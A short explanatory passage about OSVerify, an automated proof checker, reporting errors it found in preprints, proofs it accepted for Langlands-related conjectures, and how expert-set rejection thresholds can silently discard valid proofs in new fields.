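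Stronger models do better than these figures suggest, since Nie and colleagues deliberately used weaker ones to imitate work beyond a checker's ability. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tested it on, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some field. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions held after revision. Paired with a problem-solving system, OSVerify also passed proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, a large research effort linking number theory with other fields. Experts confirmed these proofs too.

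These successes all depended on experts who could recognise a real error or a valid proof. Setting the threshold also depends on experts, because it requires proofs already known to be valid. In a new field, a developer would have to use a threshold set on easier work, and it might discard far more valid proofs than intended.

That mistake would be hard to notice because nobody reads the rejected pile. Suppose OSVerify's false rejection rate in the example were really 20%, so that it discarded four valid proofs instead of one. If experts read a random 50 of the roughly 570 rejected proofs, they would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one of the four.
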